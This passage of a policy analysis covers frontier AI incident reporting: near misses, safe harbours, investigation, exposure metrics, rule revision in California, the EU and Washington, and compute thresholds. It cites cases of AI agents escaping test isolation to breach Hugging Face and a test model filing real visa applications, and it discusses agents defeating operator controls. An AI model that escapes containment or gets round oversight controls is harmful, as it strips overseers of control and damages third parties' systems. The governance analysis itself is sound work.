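The strongest argument for reporting near misses is that they are much more common than accidents and can have the same causes. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. The Dulles crash shows why one airline needs to hear about another's narrow escape.

In 2026, NHTSA nevertheless refused to add near misses to its crash reporting order, saying this would increase the burden on companies. It already receives thousands of crash reports a year, and has found minor collisions less informative than serious ones. Frontier AI regulators have far fewer harmful incidents to study, so they would lose more by leaving out near misses.

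Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in medicine happen up to 300 times as often as harm. If the same ratio held for AI, and five developers each had two harmful incidents a year, they would have up to 3,000 near misses a year to report. ASRS handled 106,087 reports in 2023. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes a company about two hours. Even if an AI report took ten, the five developers would spend up to 30,000 hours a year in total, or about 15 people's working time.

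The real number could be far higher, because one fault can affect thousands of agents at once. Developers could group events with the same cause, as ASRS analysts do when they combine several reports of one event. But grouping can hide the scale of a problem from the public. For years the FDA let some manufacturers summarise known problems in a database that the public could not see. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports about surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. A grouped AI report should therefore state how many events it covers, and the regulator should publish that number.

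Duplicate reporting duties add to the burden. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies. Bommasani and colleagues warn that separate processes would tire the people who have to report. One form accepted by California, New York and Illinois would remove some of this work without reducing what regulators learn.

A near miss also needs a clear definition. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests that a developer should write down why its model does not threaten national security, then report, within 24 hours of discovery, any event that weakens one of those claims. If OpenAI had claimed that agents could not get from its test machines to the internet, then under this proposal it would have had to report the forbidden internet access when its staff noticed it, weeks before the breach.

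This is a better test than asking whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased", because it compares an event with a specific claim by the company. It would work badly if developers could make vague claims, so a regulator would have to insist on precise ones. Ortega limits his proposal to publicly deployed systems, although he says it could in principle extend to internal use. Without that extension, the proposal would not have covered the research model that was mainly responsible for the breach.

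The car order offers some support for GovAI's wish to cover testing, because it applies to prototype vehicles, though only to crashes on publicly accessible roads. The Commission similarly says that the Act applies to an AI model once it leaves its test environment. GovAI would also include incidents that stay inside the company. That makes sense for agents, because the first sign that containment is failing may be an event that affects nobody outside the company.

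### Safe harbours

A safe harbour for reporting protects a person or company from some legal consequences of telling the authorities what happened. Kolt and colleagues argue that this protection would make AI developers less reluctant to disclose information that could be used against them. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were protected from legal discovery, though what they would actually do may differ.

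If reporting an accident brought immunity, a careless company could use a report to escape responsibility. The FAA avoids much of this problem by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents from its immunity. It also protects individual pilots, who gain little from breaking the rules, whereas an AI developer may profit from skipping a safeguard. Giving whole companies the same immunity would therefore be too generous.

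A narrower version could waive the penalty for an honest breach that caused no harm, provided the developer reported it within days, gave a complete account and fixed the problem. Victims could still sue, and a company that left out an important fact, as Cruise did, would lose its protection. This would answer part of the objection about legal exposure, but developers would still worry that plaintiffs could obtain the reports. Legislators would have to decide whether more candid reports were worth making lawsuits harder.

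Penalties can also improve safety. In a study cited by Wei and Heim, requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. A safe harbour should therefore supplement mandatory reports, and GovAI is right to suggest piloting it before making it permanent.

### Evidence, investigations and fixes

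An independent investigator can do little without evidence. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder stored only two hours of sound and kept running afterwards, so it overwrote the crew's conversation. AI developers also delete logs, often for good reasons such as privacy and cost. A rule could require them to keep records of high-risk agent runs for a fixed period, and to stop routine deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

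Attribution is harder for AI than for cars. A crashed car still has its identification number, but an agent that breaks into a server may leave no label, or a false one. Developers could attach a signed identifier to their agents' outgoing traffic and keep a matching record. This would help with agents that reach a wiki by accident, but less with one that bypasses the company's network controls.

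After the Hugging Face breach, METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it, which is a strong argument for independent investigation. An AI investigation board modelled on the NTSB could have the power to demand evidence but not to punish. It would need another agency to act on its findings, since the 737 MAX kept flying even after the FAA had estimated the danger. Ortega would meet that need by letting a government agency require every relevant developer to make a change. The agency should test the proposed fix first, because an order based on a mistaken diagnosis could spread a bad safeguard across the industry.

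### Security-sensitive detail and exposure

ASRS can publish a pilot's account after removing the name, because knowing about a confusing taxiway does not help anyone attack an airport. A description of a working AI exploit is still unsafe to publish after the developer's name is removed. A better precedent is how software flaws are usually handled, with the affected companies getting the details before the public does. An AI regulator could do the same, while immediately warning other developers about the type of weakness.

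None of the three systems solves the problem of measuring AI use. NHTSA does not collect mileage with its crash reports, although it can request mileage data during an investigation. The FDA often does not know how many people use a device. The Mynx study could calculate rates because the registry counted procedures, which are a natural unit of use.

AI agents have no agreed unit of exposure, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two developers each have ten escapes in a year:

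| Invented developer | Agent runs | Average length | Escapes per million runs | Escapes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 6 minutes | 10 | 100 |
| B | 100,000 | 3 hours | 100 | about 33 |

Developer B looks ten times worse per run, while developer A looks three times worse per hour. Neither measure accounts for what the agents could do, such as access the internet. Until regulators agree on a unit, they should collect both figures and avoid ranking companies by either.

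### What does not transfer to AI

Removing names from reports protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it does little to hide a frontier developer when there are only a handful. But with so few companies, a regulator can read every report closely and telephone every developer the same day. Wei and Heim add that competition may discourage AI developers from sharing information, and that the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

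AI products also change faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson learned after two years still protects passengers. If an AI investigation took two years, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Findings specific to that model would be out of date, though those about a network design or a monitoring method might still apply. Investigators should therefore publish early findings about safeguards that models share before they finish explaining one model's behaviour.

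Finally, AI incidents can be hard to reproduce. Engineers can test a broken sensor repeatedly, but a model can act differently each time it gets the same instructions. If it misbehaves in 1% of runs, investigators would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). They would also need the same model version, tools and surroundings, which in the Hugging Face case included messages from about 1,200 other agents.

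## Can the rules be corrected as fast as practice changes?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British academic, described a problem with controlling any new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what needs changing. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time a technology's effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

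Collingridge advised expecting early decisions to be wrong and keeping them easy to reverse. Under planned adaptive regulation, legislators apply this advice by setting a review date when they write a rule and arranging for someone to collect the evidence the review will need. In a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental rules, McCray, Oye and Petersen found few of this kind.

The United States has successfully revised its limits on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years. When the agency set its first limits on these particles in 1997, industry disputed the studies that linked the particles to early deaths. Congress paid for more research, and an independent institute reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main findings. The agency tightened the daily limit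 in 2006 and the annual limit in 2012, but the review that led to the 2006 change took nine years instead of five.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, shows how the method can fail. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 2011 on preliminary evidence, on condition that the manufacturer ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. But the agency had no quick way to withdraw the approval, and the manufacturer fought the withdrawal, so the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

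### How the EU can change its rules

The Commission can publish guidance on the AI Act at any time. For example, it could formally adopt its officials' view that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test. Companies would then know what the Commission expects, but guidance cannot change the Act, and a court could still reject the interpretation.

The Code of Practice can also change without legislation. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of it, and the Code's drafters called for one at least every two years, so the first would be due around mid-2027. But a company that disliked the new version could decline to sign it.

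The Commission can make some changes through a delegated act, a binding rule adopted under powers that the legislature has given it. It can use one to change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, the criteria for designating such models, or the required contents of technical documentation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

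The Commission cannot change the definition of a serious incident by delegated act; that requires an amendment to the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A full evaluation is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. The EU can act sooner, and the postponement of the high-risk duties became law less than a year after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But that amendment gave companies more time, and a new duty would probably meet more resistance.

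### Who can change the state laws

California has scheduled a yearly review of only part of SB 53, the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department of Technology must make recommendations about them by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

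The department can only advise. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so that the law kept up with the technology, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators later replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a second Assembly analysis.

The review would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because the obstacle there was the definition of a critical safety incident, which the department does not have to review.

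New York's office probably could not change the law's definition of a critical safety incident by rule, but it could require information about events outside that definition. New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule. In an emergency, they can adopt a temporary rule that takes effect at once.

Illinois's first scheduled recommendations for changing its law are not due until January 2029. Any rule a state agency wrote before then would normally need at least 45 days of public comment and a review by a legislative committee, which can block it.

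### From the Hugging Face breach to draft bills

OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that in the state's view no report was due. The governor's office later defended SB 53 as a law "designed to be updated".

On Friday 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

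The duty to monitor that OpenAI requested would not itself require reporting, so Cal OES would learn more only if the legislature also changed the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's wording also focuses on harm to third parties, so it might not cover an agent that defeated its own developer's controls without threatening anyone else's data, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal security controls.

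The legislature had ten days before its session ended on 31 August. California requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the legislature had time to pass an amendment but little time to debate one. It does not appear to have amended SB 53. No amendment appears among the main AI bills in Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026) or in Mondaq's later review of the session. Neither list is complete, but Governor Newsom asked for a new definition in September, which he would have had little reason to do if the legislature had just adopted one.

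The legislature passed two laws on independent auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that industry should not "grade its own homework". The laws could eventually make companies' claims easier to check, but they did not change which incidents a company must report, and AB 1405's main requirements for auditors do not begin until 2029.

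On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and to recommend changes to SB 53 within two months. He specifically asked how to include loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). At an Assembly hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the legislature returned (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

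On 18 November, the agencies recommended widening incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The Governor of California's announcement adds that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards.

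The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, since on the state's reading OpenAI had no report to file in July.

By 1 December, four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed. He wanted a special session, but the decision would probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "full incident reporting".

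133 days after OpenAI's disclosure, California had draft bills but no new reporting duty. If the legislature passes an ordinary bill in 2027, it will normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 529 days after the disclosure. A two-thirds vote in each house could make a law effective immediately. The legislature has already moved this fast on AI with SB 1000, a 2026 law on identifying AI-generated content that took effect as soon as Newsom signed it.

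### What Washington has done

Representative Nathaniel Moran had proposed a federal reporting requirement before the breach. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates his AI Incident Reporting Act to 25 June. Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

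The bill appears to have gone no further than its introduction, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first.

Two more House bills followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The other, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent reviews. It grew out of a bipartisan draft that already contained a reporting requirement in June, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so the breach cannot have inspired that requirement.

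*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December House vote on a combined package. The package would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and Congress could renew the ban. The office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's partner on the draft, said the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. One national rule would spare companies duplicate reports. But if its definition of an incident proved wrong, only Congress could fix it, and no state could try a better one in the meantime.

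The executive branch moved faster. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. Within days, three federal agencies published practices for handling such incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

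In their guidance, the agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies also define near misses and ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and to strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The guidance is voluntary, and no federal law yet requires frontier developers to report such incidents.

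The choice of definition makes a large difference to what a regulator would hear about:

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's August wording | Federal guidance (voluntary) | Moran bill, for designated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet from isolated machines in May | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
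| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Doubtful |
| Someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | Not as a control incident | Yes |

The federal definition is the best of the four for finding weak containment early, because it would probably have covered the warning signs in May. It would work better as law, but a state could copy it without waiting for Congress.

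### Does training compute identify the riskiest models?

Before any of these duties apply, a law has to identify the models it covers. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ has systemic risk. Both thresholds rest on the assumption that the models with the most training compute are the most dangerous.

Regulators have good reasons to start with training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter for models worth examining, but they advise against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

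The assumption becomes less accurate as training methods improve. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years (10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/8)), and a model with that ability would fall below both thresholds. The plausible range for the halving time is roughly five to 14 months, and past gains may not continue at the same rate.

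Some models already don't fit the pattern. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3, the base for its R1 model, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, yet R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how a company uses a model. The same model can run a single agent or 1,200 agents sharing a message board, but the group can divide up an attack. How much computing power a company uses to run its agents, and what it connects them to, may be a better measure of this danger.

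A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If many of those were unremarkable by then, the AI Office would spend much of its time on models that didn't need its attention.

The EU has partly prepared for these errors. A company can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Moran bill's capability thresholds would track the danger more directly, but they depend on tests that can be flawed and that come only after training. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies rather than models, selecting those that spend the most on AI research and development. That would suit in-house models that change every week, but it could miss a small company that copied a dangerous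 ability while spending little.

The incidents of 2026 mostly involved the largest developers, so they are not evidence against compute thresholds. For now, it makes sense to keep compute as the first filter and let a regulator add models that the filter misses. SB 53 does not give California this power.

### Comparing the speeds

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, so an annual summary covers roughly seven leading models.

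| Process | Length | Seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure to the federal guidance | About 12 weeks | About 2 |
| OpenAI's disclosure to California's recommendations | 17 weeks | About 2 |
| California's yearly review of definitions | 52 weeks | About 7 |
| OpenAI's disclosure to an ordinary California law passed in 2027 | 76 weeks | About 11 |
| Review of the EU Code | 2 years | About 15 |
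| Proposed federal ban on state laws | 3 years | About 22 |
| Interval between full evaluations of the AI Act | 4 years | About 30 |

The comparison overstates how often the rules need to change. A model can take the lead by a small margin without changing how anyone tests or contains models. Developers relied on isolated test environments through many changes in the lead, so a containment rule written in 2024 could still have been useful in July 2026.

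Practice can also change faster than the lead does. Eight days after announcing that it would rely more widely on monitoring models' reasoning, OpenAI released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. A law that prescribed this method would have needed review almost immediately, and legislatures can rarely amend a law that quickly.

### The costs of flexible rules

Legislators could let an agency update the rules whenever practice changes, but frequent updates would make the rules harder to plan around and to follow. A developer planning a training run that will take months needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. If the definition of an incident changed every seven weeks, companies would spend more time working out what to report, and some would get it wrong. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by changing definitions at most twice a year, except in an emergency, and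 applying the changes only to later events.

Voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad rule, but not an agency official. Legislators can keep some control by specifying what the agency may change. For example, California could let Cal OES add types of reportable incident by regulation while keeping penalties in the statute. An emergency addition could expire after six months unless the legislature approved it. The EU's procedure for delegated acts already gives elected politicians a chance to object.

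Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. Each revision gives companies another chance to influence the rules, and they have more lawyers and technical experts than the public groups on the other side. At the October hearing, California legislators asked AI companies to help write the new laws. Companies know things that legislators need to know, but the wording they suggest can be too narrow. OpenAI's August wording covers the accident the company had just had and probably misses several similar ones. An agency should publish the companies' suggestions and explain why it accepted or rejected them.

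Regulatory capture can also happen under a fixed law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions, but the legislature removed that power before passing the bill. A company that benefits from an outdated definition therefore only has to persuade the legislature not to change it.

Legislators can also reduce the need for revisions by writing rules about outcomes rather than methods. Suppose a 2025 law had required developers to test dangerous models on machines without direct internet access. OpenAI's test machines had no direct access in July 2026, but the agents still got out through a package service. A law requiring developers to keep models under test out of other people's systems, and to report any failure, would have applied whichever route the agents took. It would also still make sense if developers replaced their test environments with something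 different.

Rules about outcomes work only if somebody checks the outcomes. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced many detailed building requirements with performance goals, such as keeping water out, and left the methods largely to builders. Inspectors failed to catch designs and materials that did not work, and tens of thousands of homes leaked and rotted. Frontier AI is harder to regulate this way because the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe, and a regulator cannot wait for one before learning that a safeguard has failed. The rule therefore has to cover something earlier and more frequent, such as an agent getting past a control.

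The statute should probably specify that kind of outcome and leave the methods to guidance. The October federal guidance could supply both. Its definition of a control incident does not depend on how an agent escapes, so a legislature could adopt that definition and leave agencies to revise the advice on logs and monitoring.
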